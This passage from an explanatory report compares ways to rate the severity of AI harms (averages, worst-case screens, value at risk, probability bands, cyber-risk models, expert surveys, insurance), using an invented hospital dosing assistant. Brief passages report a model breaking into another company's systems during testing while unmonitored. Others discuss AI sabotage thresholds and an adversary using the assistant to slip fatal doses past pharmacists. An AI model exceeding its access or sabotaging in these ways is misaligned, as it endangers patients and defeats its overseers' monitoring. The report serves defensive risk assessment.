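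The records suggest that mild outcomes are common. In an earlier set of human ratings, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, the overall harm was negligible in 46 incidents, minor in 19, moderate in 12, severe in 6 and unclear in 16. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker and found that 1,166 were rated 1 ("Negligible") for direct financial harm and 10 were rated 5. The second result is weaker evidence because "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and many of the 1,166 probably had nothing to do with money.

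Giudici and colleagues also caution against treating the levels as evenly spaced numbers. They use an index from *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) that plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each level and takes the area under the curve. The index is meant to avoid false precision, but it spaces the levels evenly along one axis, so it appears to rise and fall with the ordinary average rating.

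### What incident reports leave out

The largest gap is the number of uses in which nothing went wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents combines how often people report harm, how widely they use the system, and how often a use does harm.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using figures published by OpenAI, and assuming that other companies' chatbots were similar, they estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations seeking such support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the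 share with a bad response fell from around 60% to a third. Anyone relying only on the database would have badly underestimated the problem and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation.

The database also depends on journalism. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that it over-represents cases that attract attention and misses harms that don't occur as separate events. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*. A hospital would therefore learn very little about AI failures in discharge summaries from an average across the whole database.

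Rating the average outcome can also understate near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. It rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, but the potential harm at 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited the database. An assessor who averages only realised harm would enter the lower figure. Reporting laws do little to correct this, because under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers mostly have to report only after harm has occurred.

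These gaps bias the average in both directions. Journalists ignore most trivial errors, so the average reported incident is worse than the average failure. But the records can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet, which makes the average look less severe.

### Rare harms and new systems

That last gap is the main objection to averages. A new system has no record of its rare harms, and in the hospital example those harms make up most of the average. Even if the invented figures are exactly right, there is an 82% chance that nobody dies in the first year. Records from such a year would give an average of about 0.65, well under half the true figure. With one death, the average would be about 5.6, so a manager who updated the rating every January would mostly be responding to chance.

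The best reply is that the hospital can estimate an average from more than its own short record. Doctors already know a lot about what an overdose of a blood thinner does, and the drug has the same effect whoever wrote the instruction. The hospital can take severity from that older evidence and use its own data for how often the assistant makes mistakes and how often pharmacists catch them. It can also study the 180 errors a year that pharmacists stop and ask what harm each would have caused. This works less well if the assistant makes kinds of mistakes that people rarely make.

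When there is little evidence, Srivastava's rule is to record an upper limit or state that no estimate is possible, and never to enter zero by default. The rule is sound, but the upper limit can be too high to be much use. After 20 errors without a death, the hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such errors are fatal. To lower that limit below 1%, it would need 299 errors in a row without a death, which would take 15 years.

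Srivastava doesn't rely on averages alone, because an average loss "can be small while a severe outcome is possible". R-BED therefore also requires an organisation to work through at least one severe but plausible scenario for each serious type of harm, even when the average is good. For the hospital, that scenario might be a month in which the assistant repeats one wrong dose and the pharmacists are too busy to notice. R-BED also allows measures of the worst part of the range where the data can support them.

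## The case for rating the greatest possible harm

A "severe but plausible" scenario depends on the assessor's judgment of what is plausible. An assessor who calls an outcome implausible may have good evidence against it or may never have thought of a way it could happen, and the rating is the same in both cases. AI developers also misjudge what is plausible. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI underestimated what a model could do, and so was not monitoring it when it broke into another company's systems during testing.

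A very low estimate of likelihood can be far too low if there is even a small chance that the assessor is wrong. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the assessor has misunderstood the system and the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possible misunderstanding.

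Such mistakes matter most when nobody can undo the harm. If the hospital underestimates how often its assistant delivers summaries late, it can correct the estimate next month, but a company that underestimates how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon may not be able to correct the mistake in time. According to this argument, when harm may be irreversible and the system is poorly understood, assessors should start from the theoretical maximum severity, and anyone who wants a lower rating should have to produce evidence for it.

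### Imagining an adversary at the controls

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) offers a practical method for finding the worst outcome. The assessor first lists the AI component's "targets", the things it can affect. In a chemical plant, the target could be an electrical signal, a valve, the flow of a fluid or a reaction further downstream. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend choosing targets at many different scales because each description may bring different consequences to mind.

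For each target, the assessor imagines that a human adversary has taken control of the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The assessor then estimates that harm, including financial losses, injuries and any other damage. This shortcut is useful because the assessor doesn't have to explain how the AI would come to fail so harmfully, which is often the hardest part to imagine with a new system.

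Williams and Yampolskiy base their worst case on the harm a human adversary could do with control of the component. This gives a lower figure than the worst possible malfunction, which they argue would be "unimaginably unlikely" or would need a superhuman AI in control, and people can reason about it. They still treat the figure as a cap and expect accidents to do much less damage almost every time, since most AI failures involve no malice. They found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database.

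A human adversary is a somewhat less suitable stand-in for an AI system now than in 2021. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One human adversary may be too weak a stand-in for an agent like that, but is probably strong enough for the hospital's assistant, which can only write text.

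A bigger problem is deciding how far the damage spreads. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component controlling cooling at a nuclear plant. One assessor might put the maximum harm at a lost day of production, because the backup cooling would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too and count the loss of the reactor core. A third might notice that the containment could also fail, in which case a meltdown could harm millions of people nearby. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore treat the figure as only a rough measure of how much power the AI has over its surroundings.

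The method also depends partly on what assessors can imagine. For a robot vacuum cleaner, Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the maximum harm at a few hundred dollars, for instance if an adversary knocked over furniture or drove the robot down the stairs. After they had written that section, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They acknowledge in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible, so their estimated maximum was too low even for an ordinary household accident.

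### How AI developers define severe harm

Companies that build the most advanced models first decide how bad a harm must be to count as severe, and then ask whether a model could contribute to a harm that bad.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but still applied it to Astra in September.

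Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" without a number, as the worst harms that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions elsewhere. Legal definitions can cover much smaller harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws that contain such definitions, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

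Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set each level, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm along them.

OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are one result of this kind of analysis. A model has "High" capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It has "Critical" capability if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them even during development for a Critical one. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had reached it but couldn't rule that out.

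One of Anthropic's thresholds resembles the adversary method. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic asks whether such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, "if directed toward this goal". A developer can use further evidence to address the separate question of whether the systems have any tendency to do so.

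None of this produces a severity rating for a particular failure. An FMEA team starts with a failure, such as a wrong dose, and asks how bad the result would be, whereas a developer fixes the severity in advance and then studies the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards. Many of the developers' scenarios don't involve a malfunction, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is doing what its user wants. One death every five years in the invented hospital is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and OpenAI says it handles many less severe harms by other means.

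The frameworks also stop short of the greatest possible harm. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria. Someone must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm, a plausible scenario must reach that level of severity, and tests must be able to measure the relevant abilities. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Google likewise looks for foreseeable paths. A path that nobody has thought of meets neither company's criteria, so the problem of imagination remains. But these companies do take seriously some harms that have never happened.

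A very high severity threshold can exclude lesser harms that still need managing. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a lower tier for "significant but not severe levels of harm". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against both tiers. The new tier fits Google DeepMind's (2025) aim for the framework, which was to address risks in proportion to their severity. It also suggests that considering only the worst harms had left out some that Google wanted to manage.

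### A worst-case rule in US environmental law

American environmental law provides a rare test of compulsory worst-case analysis. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the process, issued rules for cases where important information was missing. If an agency found the information too expensive to get, or did not know how to get it, and still wanted to proceed, it had to include a "worst case analysis" in its study and indicate how probable the worst case was.

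This resembles the situation that advocates of the maximum have in mind, where the harm may be serious and is poorly understood. Under the rule, a federal appeals court in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas. An agency could no longer discuss only smaller spills just because it lacked the data for a large one.

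But the rule set no limit on the cases agencies had to consider. Critics complained that this led to endless speculation, since someone could always propose a worse case. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with one that required agencies to admit what they did not know, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the "reasonably foreseeable" impacts. The Council expressly included unlikely but catastrophic impacts, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, avoided pure conjecture and stayed within reason.

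The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. An appeals court had held that the Forest Service had to do a worst-case analysis of the effects on mule deer if it could not otherwise make a reasoned assessment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis. It also accepted the Council's reasons for dropping the requirement, including the concern that highly speculative harms would distort decisions.

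Neither version of the rule is in force, because the Council withdrew all of its regulations under the Act in 2025. But since Congress amended the Act in 2023, the Act itself has required agencies to cover reasonably foreseeable environmental effects.

The precedent counts against rating the literal maximum, but less than it might seem. The 1986 rule kept rare catastrophes in the analysis and removed only those without evidence. It also governed what agencies had to study, and nobody used it to assign a severity score. The best reply from those who favor rating the maximum is that credible evidence about a new AI system may appear only after a disaster. That can happen, but evidence can include more than past deaths. If tests show that a model can complete the difficult steps of an attack, that is credible evidence that it could cause harm this way, even if nobody has yet used it to do so.

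### Working out the hospital's maximum

The hospital example has the same stopping problem. The assistant drafts about 5,500 summaries a day, and an adversary who took control of it could change every one to give a fatal dose. If no pharmacist checked the drafts, every patient followed the instructions and every dose killed, about 5,500 people would die from one day's summaries. The earlier figure of hundreds of deaths assumed a single repeated error rather than an adversary.

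Every part of this is far-fetched. Some patients go home without any drugs, others use a skin cream that would not kill them at any dose, and doctors would probably notice something long before the last patient died. But the theoretical maximum takes no account of likelihood, so there is no reason to stop at one day:

| Assumptions | Deaths if every dose that gets through is fatal |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists catch 90% and have the assistant switched off after an hour | about 23 |
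| One day without any checks | about 5,500 |
| One week without any checks | about 38,000 |
| One year without any checks | 2,000,000 |

An assessor could go further and include other hospitals that use the same model. The first row assumes that drafts arrive evenly around the clock, at about 228 an hour. It also assumes an unsophisticated adversary. A more patient one could add 200 fatal doses a year, doubling the usual number of errors, and hope that nobody investigates. If pharmacists caught errors at their usual rate, 20 patients a year would die until the attack ended.

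To get a usable number, the hospital needs a stopping rule that specifies what the adversary controls and for how long, which safeguards still work, and how far to follow the consequences. Williams and Yampolskiy limit the adversary to human abilities and to the AI component itself, but their cooling example shows that this leaves much undecided. If the hospital assumes that the adversary controls only the assistant, has one day, and gets past every check that depends on human attention, while separate software keeps working, the greatest possible harm is 5,500 deaths.

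Somebody still has to decide that one day is long enough, which is the kind of judgement that rating the maximum was supposed to avoid. The advocate can fairly reply that the hospital makes this decision once, in writing, and applies it to every system. It is easier to be strict at that stage because no particular product depends on the decision. An assessor looking for the worst plausible outcome has to make a new judgement for each failure, often while a project manager waits for the answer.

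### The maximum as a first screen

Rating the greatest possible harm is more useful for deciding which systems need a closer look than for ranking their failures. Williams and Yampolskiy use it in roughly this way, treating damage potential as decisive for whether an AI system needs safeguards at all. Most research systems don't need complex safeguards, because they control nothing important and only scientists see their output. A welding robot needs several layers of protection even if its software is simple, because the robot can badly injure someone. Where the potential damage is high, they recommend human oversight and safeguards that don't rely on AI.

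Google's capability levels work in a similar way. If a model reaches none of them, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release. That judgement covers only the significant and severe risks in the framework, so a hospital shouldn't read it as approval to let the model write discharge summaries.

The exact maximum matters much less when it is used this way. Suppose the hospital decides to examine any system that could kill even one patient. The assistant needs a closer look whether the figure is 23 or 5,500, so a disagreement about the stopping rule doesn't change the result. A tool that only suggests times for staff meetings wouldn't need one, because an adversary could use it to waste a lot of staff time but would struggle to do anything worse. The team can then spend its effort on the assistant and use another method to compare the assistant's failures.

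Imagining that an adversary controls the assistant can also help the team choose safeguards. The software block on high doses would still work, provided that the assistant can't change it, but a written instruction to avoid high doses would offer no protection. The block wouldn't catch a missing drug or a dose that is too low, so the team would need another safeguard for those.

The serious mistake is to pass a system that should have failed, as the robot vacuum cleaner shows, so a colleague who did not work on the first estimate could spend an hour looking for a worse harm than the estimate gives. The hospital should also repeat the screen whenever it gives a system new affordances. If the meeting tool gains permission to reschedule surgery as well as staff meetings, an adversary could use it to postpone urgent operations, and the original pass no longer applies.

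## The case for reporting the whole range of outcomes

An assessor rarely knows every decision that people will base on a severity rating. In the hospital, the manager who plans staff time needs the typical outcome, the finance director needs the average, and the committee that decides on a dose limit needs to know about the rare deaths. One rating suits at most one of these people. If the assessor reports the whole range, each of them can work out the typical, average or worst plausible outcome, but they can't work out the range from a single rating of "death".

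A single rating can also stay the same when rare outcomes change, even though the decision often depends on them. Suppose a new check would prevent half the deaths and nothing else. The most common outcome would still be no injury, and the worst plausible outcome would still be death, yet with the earlier scores of 0, 1, 10 and 100 the check would remove about 30% of the average harm. An average captures this change, but it would be the same for the wrong dose as for a failure that did 1.64 points of harm every time and never killed anyone.

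The four formats that the European Union's code of practice accepts differ in how much of the range they keep. For the wrong dose, with invented sums of money, they might look like this:

| Format | Possible entry for the wrong dose | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A single word | "moderate" | Which outcome the assessor had in mind |
| A matrix entry | "unlikely" with "high" impact | How often milder injuries happen |
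| A range of percentages with a range of damage | 15–20% a year, €1–3 million | What happens outside those ranges |
| A probability distribution | 80%, 14%, 5% and 1% of 20 errors a year | How sure the assessor is of these figures |

The code also asks developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

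### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A full distribution is awkward to compare with another one, so people in finance often summarise its bad end in a single number. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes do not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst part of the range, which at 95% means the worst 5%. If $L$ is the loss and $p$ the chosen probability:

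$\mathrm{VaR}_p = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge p\}$

$\mathrm{CVaR}_p = \dfrac{1}{1-p}\displaystyle\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u \, du$

For the wrong dose, 94% of cases score 1 or less and 99% score 10 or less, so the value at risk at 95% is 10. The worst 5% of cases are the 1% that end in death and another 4% that end in lasting injury. The conditional value at risk is the average score of that 5%, which is (1 × 100 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 28.

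The missing allergy from the earlier comparison, with 3% deaths and 10% temporary injuries, shows why the second number is usually the better one:

| Measure | Wrong dose | Missing allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | No injury | No injury |
| Worst plausible outcome | Death | Death |
| Average score | 1.64 | 3.10 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 10 | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 28 | 60.4 |

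Value at risk ranks the two failures in the wrong order. A missing allergy kills three times as often as the other failure, but these deaths occur in only 3% of cases, so they all fall within the worst 5%, which does not affect value at risk. It would still be 1 if the score for a death rose from 100 to a million.

Value at risk also depends on the chosen cut-off. For the wrong dose, it is 1 at 90%, 10 at 95% and 100 at 99.5%, so an assessor who picks the percentage after seeing the results could report a loss as low as 1 or as high as 100. The assessor should also state what the loss covers. The figures above are for one error that reaches a patient. For a year with 20 such errors, value at risk at 95% is about 120 points if the errors are independent, roughly one death and two lasting injuries.

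Conditional value at risk has a weakness of its own, since it depends most on the rare outcomes, about which the hospital knows least.

### Bands instead of exact numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for assessors who can't produce exact probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible accident into steps and estimates how likely each one is. Engineers have long used it for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where they can draw on failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. AI systems have no comparable list of parts, so the method changes how assessors look for hazards and how precise they try to be.

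Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its affordances and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system's mistakes and from things it does well, such as finding security flaws for a criminal. They then write each scenario as a chain of events that ends in harm.

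Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and other kinds of harm. Likelihood has nine levels, which fall by orders of magnitude from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. To choose a likelihood band, assessors estimate the steps separately and combine them, for example:

$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$

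If an assessor put these at 50%, 1% and 2%, the scenario would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The likelihood has to refer to the stated level of harm within the stated period, so that both ratings describe the same outcome.

An assessment can cover the range of outcomes by giving a scenario several pairs of severity and likelihood. The hospital might enter both one death at 18% a year and hundreds of deaths from a repeated error at, say, 1 in 100,000. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

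When assessors disagree, they compare the reasoning behind their independent estimates and revise them if they want to. If differences remain, the team keeps the highest estimate it considers well justified. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer this to an average because they want to prevent underestimation, which seems reasonable for a possible catastrophe. It is safest to take the highest estimate only once, for the final result. If a team took it at each of four steps, and each was three times the middle estimate, the final likelihood would be 81 times what the middle estimates would give.

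The summary report card also omits much of the range. For each group of system characteristics, it shows only the highest risk level that any scenario reached, so someone who reads only that page sees something close to a worst-case rating. A second output counts the scenarios in each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning. Anyone who wants the range should ask for both as well.

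Bands this wide can hide differences between risks. If missing allergies reached 20 patients a year, as wrong doses do, the chance of at least one death would be 46% a year instead of 18%. Both figures fall in the top band, so the hospital couldn't use the bands to choose between the two problems. The method suits comparisons between scenarios whose likelihoods differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Its spreadsheet tool was still in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

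### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to estimate actual distributions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's general argument, which is that people need estimates as well as a description of how harm could happen in order to weigh costs against benefits. Estimates made without such a description tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure. For example, tests of what a model can do produce scores that are neither probabilities nor amounts of harm.

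Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the approach to nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model has four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, so annual damage would be $10 million. If AI let the same attackers make 15 attempts each and raised the chance of success to 3%, annual damage would be $22.5 million. The real models also break down the chance of success by the steps of an attack.

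Murray and colleagues first estimated what each factor would be with little or no use of AI, drawing on case studies, reports on past attacks and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if an AI system could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, discussed them, and estimated again. For the other eight, the team used language models prompted to answer as various kinds of security expert.

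Each estimate came with a range. A computer drew a value at random from each range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. This procedure, known as Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of annual damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. It was substantially higher again with a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. AI seemed to help with both the number of attacks and their quality. The human experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. The simulated experts often expected smaller increases in those quantities than the humans did, and were also more certain.

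Much of the spread in these results comes from uncertainty about the inputs, so it doesn't show how much damage varies from year to year. The hospital's four shares describe what happens to different patients, and those outcomes would still differ if the hospital knew the shares perfectly. More data could, however, reduce the uncertainty about whether 1% or 3% of errors are fatal. If a report merges this uncertainty with the differences between patients, readers can't tell whether to buy a safeguard or collect more evidence.

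Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A simulated expert could also pass all of their checks and still be wrong about the damage by a factor of ten. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists four checks: whether the estimates follow the difficulty of the tasks, whether the help from AI grows with that difficulty, whether the estimates move in the right direction when an attacker gets stronger or a defender is better prepared, and how the trends compare with those of human experts.

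### A survey with 100 points to spread

Experts can also estimate a range directly, without a model of each step. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks within their own areas of knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's results and reasons. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

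For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. According to the website of the research group, MIT FutureTech, "minor" harm includes severe injuries but no deaths, "substantial" harm includes 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm covers up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in damage, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. If several kinds of harm applied, experts used the highest level.

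The hospital could fill in the same form. It expects 100 errors to reach patients in five years, with about a 63% chance of at least one death. Leaving aside a mass accident, it would put 63 points on "substantial" and 37 on "minor".

Saeri and colleagues report these results for the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks:

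| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first three risks have the same average, but experts gave competition a noticeably lower chance of catastrophe. The intervals overlap a good deal, so this is only modest evidence of a real difference. A second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures, is a better example of what averages can hide. Average severity fell by only about half a point or less for every risk, but the chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competition and 12% for dangerous capabilities.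 Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the measures were hardly worth taking.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without new measures. With those measures, five remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. Adding these percentages doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks.

There are good reasons to doubt the absolute levels. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths. The scale also has a gap, since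 a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

The averages also leave out the disagreement between experts, which was greatest at the catastrophic end. A mean of 20% could come from a panel that all said 20%, or from one where a fifth were certain and the rest saw no chance. An assessor at a hospital could copy the format in an hour, without software, by asking five of its pharmacists to spread 100 points over the four outcomes of a wrong dose, and should keep each pharmacist's answers.

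### Pricing a disaster before it happens

Insurers estimate the losses from rare disasters, and they lose money if their estimates are too low. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes applying this skill to the most severe AI risks. The proposal is modelled on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Carpenter explains in AI Frontiers that each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes one hypothetical attack in detail, such as an attack on physical infrastructure or a cyber attack on cloud providers and data centres. Insurers then estimate what the attack would cost them.

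An exercise like this would be useful for AI because it would turn a vague fear into a list of insurance policies that would have to pay out. But one scenario a year gives only one severity. To get a range, the Treasury would have to describe several events, from an outage at one AI provider to something far worse, and someone would have to estimate how likely each one was. Insurers would also count only their own losses, which exclude harm to uninsured people and property.

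Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. One reason for concern, according to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is that many businesses depend on the same few AI models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for catastrophe models and better incident data, and argues that with enough coordination insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030.

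Markets might supply the missing likelihoods. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but become worthless if a specified disaster happens. If investors want an extra 4% a year to hold a bond against an AI disaster, they presumably put the chance of that disaster at no more than about 4% a year, and probably lower, since they also want a reward for taking the risk. The price would cover only the event in the contract, so it would add one point to the range, and the rest would need other methods.

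### False precision

Many people will object that numbers for events that have never happened only look scientific. A modeller chooses a dozen inputs by judgement, and a computer runs the model thousands of times to produce a figure with a decimal point. A manager may then trust "21.5%" more than "we think this is a serious risk", although both came from the same opinions.

The September 2026 workshop paper gives this objection a good deal of support. Flood models can be checked against records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. Adding more inputs to a model can make matters worse, because $n$ inputs form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might be correlated. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, which is seldom justified. For example, an AI system that is good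 at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Workshop participants doubted that complex models were worth building with such poor data, and suggested aiming for estimates that are right to within an order of magnitude.

The hospital has the same problem on a small scale. If the true share of fatal errors could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, with the share of lasting injuries unchanged, conditional value at risk could be anywhere from about 15 to 64. An assessor who writes "28.0" therefore misleads the reader. Writing "between 15 and 64, most likely about 30" solves most of that problem, as do the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use.

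Leaving out numerical probabilities doesn't remove the guesswork. An assessor who calls a death "plausible" has judged its probability without stating it. Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain figures because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two pharmacists who both say "unlikely" may have 1% and 10% in mind, and they will only find out if someone asks for a number.

Some uses of a severity estimate also need less accuracy than others. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, and note that these may give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of possible safeguards. If a dose limit ranks above extra staff training whether 0.3% or 3% of errors are fatal, the hospital can choose the dose limit without knowing which figure is right.

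Numbers are much weaker as proof that a system is safe. A model covers only the scenarios someone has thought of, so many current estimates are in effect lower limits on the total risk, as the workshop participants recognised. A lower limit that is already too high is enough reason to act, but a low one doesn't justify a release. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and three other fields combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. The hospital's software block on high doses is such a guarantee, and it would be worth having even if the estimated chance of a death were small.

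## Which uses and users the deployment context includes

Assessors can't rate the severity of a wrong dose until they have decided which uses and users the deployment context includes. A software block on high doses protects patients only while the hospital's system is giving the instructions. If a patient goes home, loses the discharge summary and asks a public chatbot how many tablets to take, no software limits the dose and no pharmacist checks it, even though the hospital's system and the chatbot may use the same model.

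### How the context limits the worst outcome

Each part of the context can raise or lower the worst plausible outcome. The task matters because an error in a dose can kill someone, unlike an error in a meeting agenda. Users differ in how much they know and how readily they act on what they read. Human checks stop some mistakes, though how far to trust them is a separate judgement. The surroundings include whatever receives the output next, such as a records system that copies a dose straight into a prescription.

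Affordances are easy to confuse with the rest of the deployment context. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests advanced AI models, separates the two and defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available. Decisions about deployment, such as who gets access and through what software, help determine a system's affordances.

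The hospital could change the assistant's affordances without changing its deployment context, or the reverse. If an update let the assistant order drugs, its affordances would grow while the staff, patients and task stayed the same. If the hospital instead put the text-only assistant on its public website, pharmacists would no longer be involved, even though the affordances hadn't changed. Either change could make a death more likely, so a rating should record both the affordances and the context.

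Apollo Research also separates what a system can do with its present affordances from what it could do by using them to gain others. For example, an assistant that can read a shared folder may be able to use passwords stored there to gain access that a list of its official permissions would leave out.

### One wrong dose in three places

Suppose a hospital, a pharmacy school and a public chatbot all use the same model, and it gets one dose in 10,000 wrong in each. The figures for all three are invented. The school's teachers generate 20,000 practice cases a year about imaginary patients. The chatbot answers 10 million dosing questions a year, and half of the people who get a wrong answer act on it. As in the hospital, 1% of the wrong doses that people take are fatal.

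| | Hospital | Pharmacy school | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the dose | Pharmacists, doctors, patients | Students and teachers | Anyone, including worried parents |
| Check before anyone acts | A pharmacist reviews each draft | A teacher marks the exercise | None |
| Wrong doses a year | 200 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Wrong doses that reach a patient | 20 | 0 | 500 |
| Worst plausible outcome | Death | A student fails an exam | Death |
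| Expected deaths a year | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |

The chatbot and the hospital get the same severity rating, but the likelihood is 25 times as high for the chatbot.

The school's rating is lower because there is no patient. It seems fair to discard the outcome in which a student remembers the wrong dose for years and kills somebody with it after qualifying, because the error would have to get past the student's teachers, the licensing exam, a colleague and the pharmacy's software.

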